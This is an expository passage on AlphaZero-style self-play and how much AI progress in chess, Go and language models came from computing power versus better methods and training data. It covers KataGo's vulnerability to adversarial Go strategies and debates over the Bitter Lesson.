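The rules of the game keep this process from merely reinforcing its own errors, because they determine who won. An untrained network cannot recognize positions that lead to checkmate, but some random games end in checkmate, and a search that starts a move or two earlier can find it. The network learns to recognize such positions, and later searches can then find ways to reach them from earlier in the game.

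Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, give the quantity that training tries to reduce, called the loss:

loss = (*z* − *v*)² − Σ *π* log *p* + *c*‖θ‖²

The sum runs over all moves, and θ stands for the network's parameters, the millions of numbers that training adjusts. The last term is a small penalty that discourages very large parameters.

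Suppose a position has three legal moves, and the network gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The search spends 20%, 75% and 5% of its effort on them. The network estimated the result at 0.2, and the player went on to win, which counts as 1. The result term of the training loss is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. The move term is −(0.2 × log 0.6 + 0.75 × log 0.3 + 0.05 × log 0.1), or about 1.12. If the network had matched the search exactly, the move term would have been about 0.69, so training shifts probability toward the second move.

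AlphaGo Zero overtook the version that beat Lee after 36 hours of training and finished its first run in three days, after 4.9 million games. For comparison, DeepMind also trained a similar network on human games. That network was better at predicting human experts' moves, but the self-taught program beat it within a day of training. After a longer run of 40 days, the program was rated 5185 on DeepMind's scale, while its network alone, without search, was rated 3055, so search added more than 2,000 points.

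### Nine hours of chess

AlphaZero, the version for several games, used the same search settings for chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) but trained a separate network for each. It accounted for draws and dropped a few features that suited only Go, such as treating rotated boards as equivalent.

| Game | Training time | Games of self-play | Overtook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 9 hours | 44 million | Stockfish 8, after 4 hours |
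| Shogi | 12 hours | 24 million | Elmo, a champion program, after less than 2 hours |
| Go | 34 hours | 21 million | the AlphaGo that beat Lee, after 8 hours |

News reports emphasized the four hours, but DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's neural network chips, called TPUs, to play the games and 64 newer ones to adjust the network. One chip would have needed more than five years to play the chess games.

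The published settings allow a rough estimate of the computation. Each chip examined 800 positions in 40 milliseconds, or 20,000 a second, so 5,000 chips examined about 3 trillion positions in nine hours. The network had about 40 main layers. For each of the 64 squares, a layer computed 256 numbers from the 256 numbers for each square in the three-by-three block centered on that square. That is 64 × 9 × 256 × 256, or 38 million multiplications per layer and 1.5 billion per position. At a trillion operations a second, the fastest supercomputer of 1997 would have needed about 150 years for the multiplications alone, compared with about 20 years for AlphaGo's training.

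Self-play was an old idea in chess. Silver and colleagues list several earlier programs that learned to evaluate positions. NeuroChess, from 1995, won 13% of its games against an ordinary program. Giraffe, from 2015, trained a network by self-play and reached the level of an international master, far below the best engines. These programs used much less computing power than AlphaZero, but they also used alpha-beta search and, in most cases, inputs that people had designed. Conventional Monte Carlo tree search had also done poorly in chess.

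Silver and colleagues suggest why the combination worked better. A neural network sometimes badly misjudges a position. Minimax selects extreme values, so it tends to carry the largest error up to the position on the board. Monte Carlo tree search averages many evaluations, so the errors partly cancel.

### The 2017 match and the rematch

AlphaZero played 100 games against Stockfish 8, which had won a major engine championship in 2016. AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none, which corresponds to a lead of about 100 Elo points.

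Many chess programmers objected to the conditions. Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original developers, pointed out that each side had exactly one minute per move, so Stockfish could not use its rules for saving time on easy moves. The version of Stockfish used was a year old, and its developers had done little testing with as many as 64 threads (streams of work running in parallel). Its table of stored positions was limited to one gigabyte, enough for roughly 100 million entries, although it examined 4.2 billion positions in a minute. It also had no opening book. DeepMind had published only ten of the games.

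DeepMind answered most of these objections in the full paper, published in *Science* in December 2018. It reported a new match of 1,000 games, with three hours per side plus 15 seconds per move. Stockfish ran on 44 processor cores, with 32 gigabytes of memory for stored positions and access to endgame databases. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew 839. That implies a lead of about 52 Elo points, roughly half the earlier one, so the critics were right that the first conditions had exaggerated the gap. But AlphaZero still won, and it also won when it had only a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time.

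Hardware is harder to equalize. In the 2017 match, AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions a second and Stockfish 70 million. Silver and colleagues describe AlphaZero's selective search as arguably more "human-like", as Shannon had proposed. But AlphaZero performed a few hundred times as many operations as Stockfish, although simpler ones. Its four TPUs performed about 120 trillion multiplications a second, at 1.5 billion per position, while Stockfish's 64 threads ran at about 200 billion processor cycles a second in total.

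Stockfish could not have used those operations, because a TPU multiplies large tables of numbers, while Stockfish mostly generated moves and followed branching rules. AlphaZero's advantage came partly from a method that could run on such a chip.

Later tournaments offered a more even test. Volunteers built Leela Chess Zero, an open-source version of AlphaZero that ran on graphics cards. Between early 2019 and mid-2020, it and Stockfish traded the title of the Top Chess Engine Championship. Stockfish's evaluation function was still entirely hand-built, so for over a year learned and hand-built knowledge performed about equally well on the organizers' hardware.

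### What the network learned and what people supplied

AlphaZero stored a great deal of chess knowledge in about 24 million parameters. During training it discovered all 12 of the openings that people play most often. Thomas McGrath and colleagues at DeepMind, working with the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, later found that they could estimate many of the quantities in Stockfish's hand-built evaluation, such as material and king safety, from the network's internal activity, and that these signals emerged during training.

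In Deep Blue, grandmasters and engineers had produced such knowledge one feature at a time. In AlphaZero, 44 million games produced it. This replaced years of programmers' work with chip-years, but people still supplied several things:

- **The rules.** The program used them to generate legal moves, simulate positions during search and score finished games.
- **The network design.** Its layers follow the grid of the board, so each square first combines information from its neighbors. This suits Go better than chess, where a queen can cross the board in one move.
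- **The learning procedure.** People designed the search, the loss and the size of each search, and they set a maximum length for games.
- **The exploration rule.** The program adds random noise to its move probabilities so that it tries unexpected moves, and people scaled the noise to the usual number of legal moves in each game.

None of this is chess strategy, and most of it applied unchanged to all three games. Silver and colleagues also tried a simpler way of representing moves in chess and shogi. The program trained slightly more slowly but became almost as strong, so the choice of representation mattered little.

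AlphaZero shows that one algorithm can acquire expert knowledge of several games without expert help. This is still far short of human-level AI. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), a network trained for chess cannot play Go well.

### Stockfish adopts a network

In August 2020 Stockfish gained a very different kind of neural network, which the Japanese shogi programmer Yu Nasu had designed in 2018 to run quickly on ordinary processors. It is called NNUE, the initials of "efficiently updatable neural network" in reverse order.

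The network's input is a list of about 41,000 yes-or-no facts for each side, such as "my king is on g1 and there is an enemy knight on f4". At most 30 of these are true at once. The first layer stores 256 numbers for each fact and adds together the sets for the true facts. When a piece moves, only two or three facts change, so the program subtracts the old numbers and adds the new ones instead of starting again. If the king moves, it recomputes that side in full. The later layers need about 17,000 multiplications, compared with AlphaZero's 1.5 billion.

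The developers tested the network against the hand-built evaluation in 60,000 fast games. It gained 93 Elo points, even though it slowed the search, and it gained 89 in a test with eight threads and more time. An engine on eight threads examines several million positions per move. In that range, Stockfish 8 gained only about 24 points per doubling of speed in Hippke's experiments, so the network's 89-point gain was equivalent to nearly four doublings.

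The original network got its knowledge from the old program, because the developers trained it to predict the scores that Stockfish gave to positions after a search of moderate depth. This resembles one round of AlphaZero's cycle, except that it started from a hand-built evaluation instead of random play. The developers trained later networks largely on positions from Leela's self-play games.

Stockfish kept its hand-built evaluation for some positions until 2023, when the developers removed it because it no longer helped enough. Since version 16.1, released in 2024, the engine has used a large network for most positions and a small, fast one when one side is far ahead. It still uses alpha-beta search, with many hand-written rules about which moves to skip or search less deeply. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) calls Stockfish 17 the strongest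 chess engine.

AlphaZero replaced both the search and the evaluation of the traditional chess program, but Stockfish became stronger by replacing only the evaluation. Alpha-beta search was still competitive once it used a learned evaluation instead of a handwritten one.

### Chess without search

If training can store the results of search in a network, a large enough network might not need to search during play. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss and colleagues, 2024) tested this with a 270-million-parameter transformer, the type of network used in language models. Given a position and a legal move, the network estimated the player's chance of winning after that move. The program chose a move by comparing these estimates for all legal moves, without looking at any replies.

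The program reached a blitz rating of 2895 against people on the website Lichess, which the researchers call grandmaster level. Online ratings are not directly comparable with those of the International Chess Federation. The program also solved difficult puzzles, although it learned from individual positions and never played against itself.

The network learned chess from Stockfish 16's evaluations, and human games only supplied the positions. Stockfish evaluated every legal move in the positions from 10 million Lichess games. These 15 billion or so evaluations would have taken 8,864 days, or 24 years, on a single processor. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), by the Leela developers, describes this as distilling a search-based program into a network.

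Leela's networks show that self-play can also supply chess knowledge. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) examined a 15-layer network trained on self-play games. The network chose moves without search and won all five games against a player rated above 2100. It also did well on puzzles, but five games against an opponent well below master strength are weak evidence of grandmaster play.

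In both cases, the program did little or no searching during play because other programs had searched extensively before it was finished.

### Exchanging training for search

Andy Jones, in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), measured how much computation during play can be replaced by more computation during training. He chose Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board, because he could make it harder by enlarging the board. He trained about 200 AlphaZero-style programs of different sizes on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, using about 500 hours on gaming graphics cards. He could judge them all against an existing program that plays perfectly on these boards.

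On the 9 × 9 board, a program trained ten times as much could play equally well with about one fifteenth as much search, for example by examining 10 positions per move instead of 150. This trade-off held until the program examined only one position per move. Because training is done once and search is repeated on every move, a developer whose program will play many games has reason to train more.

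Jones had expected search to take much less computation than training. He suggested that the exchange is close to even because search has to solve only the position on the board, while training has to improve play in every position that might arise.

Playing strength also rose with training, by about 500 Elo points for each tenfold increase, until it approached perfect play. Jones found no sudden jumps that might have indicated a key insight. A program with twice as much training as its opponent won about two games in three. Adding a row and a column to the board multiplied the training needed for perfect play by seven. If that continued, perfect play on a 13 × 13 board would take about 2,400 times as much training as on 9 × 9, or about 300 days on one card instead of just under three hours.

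According to *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024), other researchers found similar patterns in Connect Four and Pentago. All of these results describe a fixed algorithm, so they support forecasts of how more computing power will affect that algorithm, but they do not measure the effect of changing it.

### KataGo's savings

*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes changes to AlphaZero's training procedure that reduce the computation it needs. David Wu, who worked at the trading firm Jane Street, used them to train a program called KataGo. After 19 days on about 27 graphics chips, KataGo was stronger than ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reproduction of AlphaZero, which had trained for about two weeks on 2,000 chips of the same type. KataGo used 1.4 chip-years and ELF used 74, so KataGo needed about 50 times less computation. Wu estimates that DeepMind's main Go run took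 41 TPU-years.

To see where the gains came from, Wu removed one technique at a time in shorter runs of about two days and measured how much longer the program took to reach the same strength.

| Technique | Saving | Specific to Go? |
|---|---|---|
| Search thoroughly on only some turns and quickly on the rest | 1.37 times | No |
| Force the search to try unlikely moves, then remove the useless ones from the training data | 1.25 times | No |
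| Let the network combine information from the whole board | 1.60 times | No |
| Also train the network to predict the opponent's reply | 1.30 times | No |
| Also train it to predict the final score and who will own each point | 1.65 times | Yes |
| Give it inputs about captures and safe groups, and shorten the end of games | 1.55 times | Yes |

The technique in the top row addresses a conflict in AlphaZero's training. Each game gives the network only one result to learn from, so learning to predict results requires many quick games, but learning to choose moves requires thorough searches. KataGo searched thoroughly on a quarter of its turns and trained only on those positions. It searched quickly on the other turns to finish games with less computation.

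Predicting the owner of each point also helps a program locate its mistakes. The final result alone doesn't identify which part of the board the program misjudged, but if it learns that it lost the lower left corner, it can correct its evaluation of that area.

Together the techniques reduce the computing power needed by a factor of about nine, with the general ones contributing a factor of 3.6 and the Go-specific ones 2.6. Wu thought the true total was larger, since several techniques were still becoming more effective when he stopped the short runs. Differences in software and equipment may explain some of the rest of the 50-fold saving. That saving equals between five and six doublings of computing power, or about 11 years of Moore's law, but KataGo appeared only 14 months after AlphaZero's chess results. Counted in doublings, more than a third of the measured ninefold saving depended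 on knowledge of Go.

### An attack on superhuman Go programs

Self-play also left weaknesses. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes a program trained only to beat KataGo, which by then had received over 15,000 chip-days of training. Amateurs could beat the program, but it won nearly all its games against KataGo running at settings considered superhuman.

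The attacking program's best strategy was to let KataGo surround one of its groups, then surround the ring of stones KataGo had formed. KataGo seemed not to detect the danger until it was too late to save the ring. A human player can see this kind of threat easily. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, learned the method and used it to beat KataGo without help from a computer.

The attack still worked when KataGo searched up to 10 million positions per move, far more than it needs to beat any professional. KataGo had rarely met such rings in self-play, presumably because neither side had a reason to build them, so its network misjudged them and its search relied on the network's judgment. David Levy exploited gaps in a chess program in much the same way in 1984, although those gaps came from its programmers.

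KataGo's developer added examples of the attack to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested the result by training new attackers, one of which won 65% of its games against the December 2023 version. The developer then added that attack to the training, but another new attacker won 56% against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move. The later attacks used rings of a different shape. The researchers also tried a different network design and repeated rounds of attack and defense, and newly trained attackers defeated those as well. The defenses made attacks harder to find, but by mid-2024 they had not removed the weakness.

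Through self-play, the program learned enough to beat every professional, but it did not learn something that a moderately skilled amateur knows. People could not see this weakness from its high Elo rating, which measures results against ordinary opponents.

### "The Bitter Lesson" and Brooks's reply

These programs are the best-known evidence for the thesis that computing power eventually beats human knowledge. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error), also applied the thesis to Deep Blue. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he finds this pattern throughout 70 years of AI research. His explanation is that computing power hardly changes during a single research project, so the quickest way to improve a program is to add human knowledge. Over a longer period, computation becomes far cheaper, and search and learning, which can use it, overtake the hand-built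 programs. Sutton adds that hand-built knowledge eventually stops helping and can make a program worse at using more computation. He recommends building in methods of discovery rather than what people have already discovered.

Sutton writes in his essay that progress came when computation was available "and a means was found to put it to good use", so he does not claim that computing power is sufficient. Rogers (2026), a language researcher, distinguishes a hard reading of the essay, that scale is all you need, from a soft one, that methods relying on human knowledge have historically lost to those relying on computation. AlphaZero supports only the soft reading, because it needed a new training procedure as well as 5,000 chips.

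Stockfish is stronger evidence for Sutton, since its developers had spent years refining the hand-built evaluation and removed it anyway. But Sutton's lesson is little help in deciding when to change methods. Researchers who trained chess networks in 1995 were following it and would have had to wait 22 years to beat the hand-built programs. KataGo's Go-specific techniques also fit poorly with the claim that human knowledge gets in the way, since they did no visible harm. However, they gave less improvement than one and a half doublings of computing power, which hardware would normally supply in about three years.

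The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within about a week in *A Better Lesson*. He objects that human ingenuity has moved rather than disappeared, since people still design the network for the problem and collect and label the training examples. He also complains that learning programs need far more examples than people do, that only large companies can pay for the training, that Moore's law is slowing, and that special-purpose chips tie the hardware to particular solutions. He wants researchers to count the total cost of a system, including the human work.

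His point about network design holds for AlphaZero, whose layers match a game board, but the same design worked for three games and took far less work than designing 8,000 features for chess alone. His point about labeled examples applies to the transformer trained by Ruoss and colleagues, although the labels came from Stockfish. It does not apply to self-play, where the labels come from the rules of the game.

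Brooks is right that AlphaZero needed a huge number of examples. Someone who played ten games a day for thirty years would finish about 110,000, and AlphaZero played 400 times as many. KataGo weakens his argument about cost, since Wu reports that people have trained programs to strong amateur level within days on a single graphics chip. TPUs are special-purpose chips, as Brooks says, but they can run any neural network, whereas Deep Blue's chips could only play chess.

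Brooks also compares the 2,500 watts that self-driving cars use for computing with the brain's 20 watts. AlphaZero's chess training used less energy than one might expect from this comparison. If each of the 5,000 TPUs drew about 40 watts, together they used 1,800 kilowatt-hours in nine hours, about as much as a brain uses in ten years. Counting the computers that held the chips would at least double the figure.

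### Sutton's position since 2025

Sutton has since distanced himself from the idea that more computing power is the main answer. In IBM's German-language article *Der Mann, der der KI das Lernen beigebracht hat*, he says that more computing power helps but is not the central part of intelligence, and that progress depends on better learning algorithms. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he called the bitter lesson "an empirical observation about a particular period in history" that need not hold for the next 70 years.

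Sutton's model of progress is still AlphaZero, which he told Patel was an improvement because it "did not use human knowledge but just went from experience". Large language models use massive computation but also take in a great deal of human knowledge from text, so he expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. According to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*, he thinks discovery requires generating options, testing them and keeping the good ones, and he lists AlphaGo and AlphaZero among the systems that can do all three.

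In July 2026 Sutton left Keen, the AI company of the programmer John Carmack, to start his own lab. Constantin (2026) reports in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* that Sutton wants to build an AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts, the figure Brooks had used against him. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a Sequoia Capital podcast episode with his co-founder, Sutton argues that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent has to keep updating what it has learned.

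The rules of chess gave AlphaZero an exact simulator, in which it could play 44 million games in nine hours. An agent that learns from the world, by contrast, can gain experience only as fast as events happen. At one game an hour, 44 million games would take about 5,000 years, so Sutton's approach needs an algorithm that learns from far fewer examples than AlphaZero did.

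## Language models: how much of the progress came from computing power

AlphaZero could generate its own training examples because the rules of chess determine who has won. No such rules determine whether an essay is good, so developers train language models on text that people have already written. The model is given a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Training adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Any text can be used this way because it already contains the correct answers, and the internet holds trillions of words of it. People therefore supplied the knowledge, as they did for Deep Blue, but nobody had to turn it into rules.

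### How error falls with scale

Developers measure a model's error by its loss, the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the correct token. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind fitted a formula to the loss of many models, and Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, take it as their starting point:

*L* = *E* + *A* / *N*^α + *B* / *D*^β

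*N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens in the training text. The other letters are constants that researchers estimate from data. *E* is the part of the loss that remains however large the model and the text are, because nobody can predict every word of a text. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the text grows. Training takes about 6 × *N* × *D* operations. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so its training took about 3 × 10^23 operations.

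A huge model trained on little text wastes most of its size, so developers do best to increase both together. The avoidable part of the loss, *L* − *E*, then falls as a power of the computing power *C*. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small models and estimated that *E* is 1.9 and that

*L* − *E* is proportional to 1 / *C*^0.093.

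Suppose a model has a loss of 2.9, of which 1.0 is avoidable. Ten times as much computing power multiplies the avoidable part by 10^(−0.093), or 0.81, so the loss falls to 2.71. The probability the model typically gives to the correct token rises from 5.5% to 6.7%. Halving the avoidable part would take about 1,700 times as much computing power. The DeepMind researchers, who used different text, found an exponent of 0.154. With that exponent, halving the avoidable part would take about 90 times as much.

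Like Jones's curves for Hex, these figures apply to one kind of network trained in one way. They help a developer decide how much to spend on the current method, but they don't show what another method would achieve or which abilities a model gains when its loss falls from 2.9 to 2.7.

### Where the extra computing power came from

Epoch AI estimates that the computing power used to train frontier models has grown 4.17-fold a year since 2018 and divides the growth among three causes.

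| Cause | Growth per year | Share of the growth |
|---|---|---|
| Faster chips | 1.41 times | about 27% |
| More chips per training run | 1.69 times | about 40% |
| Longer training runs | 1.53 times | about 33% |

The three factors multiply to only 3.6, because Epoch does not have all three figures for every model. Each factor's share is based on its logarithm, so that the contributions add up.

Growth of 1.41 times a year is a doubling every two years, the usual rate of Moore's law. It includes gains from chip designs suited to the arithmetic of neural networks as well as from more transistors. Over five years, faster chips alone would have multiplied computing power by about 6, while the total grew more than a thousandfold.

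Larger clusters and longer runs, which supplied the rest, are less dependable than Moore's law was. If training time keeps growing at 1.53 times a year, a run of 100 days becomes one of about 840 days within five years, and few companies would wait that long for a model. Epoch AI therefore thinks growth may slow after 2027 unless developers add chips faster. According to Epoch AI, the leading AI supercomputers have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2019, which is roughly the rate the first two rows of the table imply. GPT-3's training run took two weeks, and xAI's Colossus could repeat it in under two hours.

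The largest training run in Epoch AI's key figures is xAI's Grok 4, which used about 5 × 10^26 operations, some 1,600 times as many as GPT-3. That is also 500 times the lowest of Cotra's biological anchors, the computation a human brain performs in thirty years. Grok 4 did not match people across most intellectual tasks, so thirty years of a brain's computation was not enough with the methods of 2025.

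### Measuring better methods

Researchers measure an improvement in method by how much it reduces the computing power needed to reach the same result. A method that needs half as much counts as a factor of two, the same as doubling the hardware. Multiplying physical computing power by this factor gives "effective compute".

Ho and colleagues collected 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and compared their losses on Wikipedia articles and on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of mostly newspaper text. They added the publication date to the scaling formula, so that a given amount of text or number of parameters counts for a fixed percentage more each year. They estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given loss halves about every 8.4 months, with a 95% range of 4.5 to 14.3 months. At that rate, better methods cut the computing power needed by a factor of about 22,000 from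 2014 to 2023, or about 14 doublings of progress. Over the same period, better hardware and more spending increased the physical computing power used in training by a factor of about a million, or 20 doublings.

Ho and colleagues also estimated how much of the improvement in performance came from each cause. The answer can depend on which upgrade comes first, as the experiments with old and new logic solvers showed, so they used Shapley values, which average a cause's contribution over every possible order. For the logic solvers, where hardware's share was 16% or 73% depending on the order, this method would give 45%. For language models, they found that computing power explains 60–95% of the gains. Between a 2018 transformer and GPT-3, its share was 93%.

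Two estimates from December 2025 put algorithmic progress higher. One is in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by Ho, Denain and colleagues at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. The other is in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, by the technical governance team at MIRI, the institute Yudkowsky co-founded.

| Estimate | What it compares | Yearly fall in the computing power needed |
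|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Loss on fixed texts, 2012–2023 | about 3-fold |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Combined scores on 38 benchmarks, mainly frontier models | about 6-fold (range 1 to 50) |
| MIRI | The cheapest model to reach a given benchmark score, 2023–2025 | 16-fold (median) to 60-fold (weighted mean) |

The 2025 method of Ho and colleagues puts every model on one scale of capability, on which GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. They assume that

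capability = *k* × ln(training operations) + *b*,

where *b* stands for the quality of the methods and data. To find *k*, they used families of Meta's Llama models, which differ in size but share a recipe. The average was 0.168, so tenfold computing power adds 0.39 points. Among frontier models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. A developer who kept the old methods would need e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6 times as much computing power, to gain as much.

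The result is very sensitive to *k*. The Llama 2 models give a *k* of 0.20 and a 4-fold annual improvement, while the Llama 3.1 models give a *k* of 0.12 and a 20-fold annual improvement. Ho and colleagues distrust the Llama 3.1 figure but found no good reason to exclude it.

MIRI's figure instead measures how quickly the computation needed to match an existing model falls, which matters for how widely a capability spreads. Followers have advantages that the leader lacked, above all distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. The searchless chess network learned from Stockfish in the same way. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with 3% of its training computation, according to Epoch AI. Distillation does save the follower computation, but most estimates leave out the computation used to train the larger model in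 the first place.

MIRI's rates also vary widely with the chosen score, from 2-fold a year at one level to 30,000-fold at another. In the forum discussion of MIRI's post, a critic argued that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, drove the result. When Aaron Scher, who wrote the post, removed them, the median stayed at 16-fold and the weighted mean fell to 44-fold. The critic withdrew that objection but kept others, including that newer models do better on benchmarks partly because developers train for those tests. Yet the critic forecast that the cost of reaching one particular score would fall about 13-fold in a year, close to what Scher expected. Both thought a threefold yearly rate was too low for catching up.

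The 2024 estimate covers only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. The later estimates include some gains from post-training, which is further training on selected tasks. They still have the same weakness as the statistics on chess programs, because methods and computing power improved together. Whitfill (2025), in *Selection bias in observational estimates of algorithmic progress*, shows that this can make estimates of progress in methods too low or too high. If the developers with the best methods in a given year also use the most computing power, some of the gain from their methods is attributed to their hardware, and the estimate is too low. It is too high if the best methods belong to developers with small budgets.

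*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the improvement in methods at 2- to 6-fold a year. Epoch's newsletter gives a guess of about 10-fold once post-training is included, with an 80% range of 2 to 50, and fairly calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". The estimates all show methods improving faster than Moore's law, but they differ on whether better methods contributed more than growing budgets.

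### A few large changes

If methods improved tenfold a year, six years would bring a millionfold saving in computing power. About six years separate OpenAI's GPT-2 from the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, and the two networks do not look different enough to explain a saving that large.

Gundlach and colleagues replaced components of a small modern transformer with older versions, one at a time, and measured how much more computing power it then needed. Most replacements less than doubled the computing power required. Multiplying all the separate gains from the newer versions, including the switch to the transformer, gives a predicted saving of 21.7-fold, but the changes together saved only 7.9-fold because some of them solve the same problem.

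Larger savings appeared in experiments that varied the scale. Before 2017 most language models were LSTMs, networks that read a text one token at a time and keep a running memory of it. Transformers compare all the tokens in a passage directly. At the small end of the experiments, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing power as a transformer to reach the same loss. To reach a lower loss it needed 29 times as much, and at computing budgets typical of 2017 it needed about 77 times as much.

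Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to a typical budget of 2023, about 10^22 operations, and divided the saving since the LSTM as follows:

| Change | Saving at a 2023 budget |
|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352-fold |
| Better balance between model size and amount of text | 3.7-fold |
| All other changes they counted | 2.6-fold |

Together these gains come to about 3,400-fold, and the first two changes account for 88% of the doublings. Both would have mattered much less without larger computing budgets. At 10^16 operations, a decade of better methods may have cut the computation needed only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold increase in computing power expected from Moore's law over the same period.

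The transformer's advantage over the LSTM, an earlier kind of network, grows with computing power, as Stockfish's advantage over older chess engines did, but to a much greater extent. The measured rate of algorithmic progress therefore depends on the starting point. A later kind of transformer, which activates only part of its network for each token, saves a constant factor of about 2 in computing power over an ordinary one, so relative to ordinary transformers there is no yearly progress. Relative to an LSTM, the same series of models appears to improve by 63% a year, but only because computing budgets keep growing.

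The weak point is the extrapolation from LSTM experiments that used fewer than 10^17 operations to training runs in 2023 that used about 100,000 times as many. Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two curves by 25% in each direction, and the two large changes still accounted for most of the saving in computation. But nobody has trained an LSTM at modern scale to check whether the curves continue.

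### Better text

Ho and colleagues could not separate the gains from better algorithms from those due to better training text, because both reduce the computing power needed. Beren Millidge (2025) argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that better text accounts for most of the measured gains, and he attributed progress from 2022 to 2024 largely to scaling up.

Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* describes a September 2026 test in which Patel and his co-author J. Han trained small models on combinations of published model recipes and public text collections, with one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. With the budget fixed at 10^19 operations, the newest text reduced the computing power needed 12-fold and the newest recipe reduced it 3.7-fold. Together they reduced it about 15-fold, or 1.57-fold a year, so here too the gains overlapped.

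Training text improved because developers collected it more widely and filtered it more strictly. The 2019 collection held web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. Some newer filters are trained programs that predict which pages will improve a model, so selection that once relied on human votes now relies partly on computing power.

Patel and Han warn against concluding that work on the models mattered little. Many changes to the networks keep long training runs on huge clusters from failing, a benefit that small experiments cannot measure. Large models may also gain less from careful selection of training text, since they have the capacity to learn from mediocre text as well. All the collections draw on a finite internet, which limits how much selection can help.

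### GPT-5, a better model from less training

Until 2025, each numbered GPT model used about 100 times as much computing power as the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* estimates that GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 operations to continue the pattern. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 very likely used less than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released a few months earlier. The exact amounts are uncertain, but GPT-5 clearly did better on most tests.

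Epoch explains this by a change in post-training. In 2024 developers learned to train "reasoning models", which write out a long chain of steps before answering and learn from whether the answer was right. For illustration, Epoch assumes that GPT-4.5 took $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training. With the new techniques, tripling either stage helped about equally, but it would have cost another $400 million for pre-training and another $4 million for post-training.

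On the scale of Ho and colleagues, GPT-4.5 scored 2.09 and GPT-5 scored 2.65. With the average *k* of 0.168, a developer who only added computing power would have needed about 28 times as much for that gain. The figure is 16 times with the highest value of *k* and 106 times with the lowest.

Scaling still worked, but it was the more expensive way to improve. According to tmychow's *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, GPT-4.5 used about ten times as much computing power in pre-training as GPT-4. tmychow used Meta's Llama 3 models to predict the resulting improvement and found that GPT-4.5 met or beat the trend. By Ho and colleagues' figures, a tenfold increase in computing power should add 0.39 points, and GPT-4.5 scored 0.49 points above GPT-4.

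The 2025 reasoning model o3 scored 0.91 points above GPT-4. Epoch estimates that training o3 took less than three times as much computing power as training GPT-4. Tripling the computing power accounts for about 0.18 points, a fifth of the gain. Better methods and data must explain most of the rest, and their share includes the contribution of any chips needed to find them.

Computing power also goes into experiments and answering questions, which complicates this result. Epoch estimates that OpenAI's spending on computing for research, mostly for experiments, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 may well have taken more computing power in total than GPT-4.5. Reasoning models also use far more computing power for each answer, much as Jones's Hex programs could replace training with search.

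Post-training could not keep producing gains with so little compute. It began at about 1% of total training compute, and by one estimate developers could increase it tenfold every four months. At that rate it would equal pre-training after eight months, and each further tripling would then add substantially to the total. Epoch therefore expected GPT-6 to need more training compute than GPT-4.5.

### One model, two scores

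In September 2026, a test of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra kept the model's training the same and changed only the software around it. The test, ARC-AGI-3, consists of games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan efficient moves (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*).

A language model needs a program, or harness, to show it the game and carry out its moves. With the Standard harness of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, a model can carry forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI features that preserve the model's internal reasoning between moves and condense long histories. The scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

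| Model | Harness | Score | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% | $26,000 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% | $19,000 |
| GPT-6 Astra, reasoning effort set to "none" | Provider Adapter | 96.7% | |

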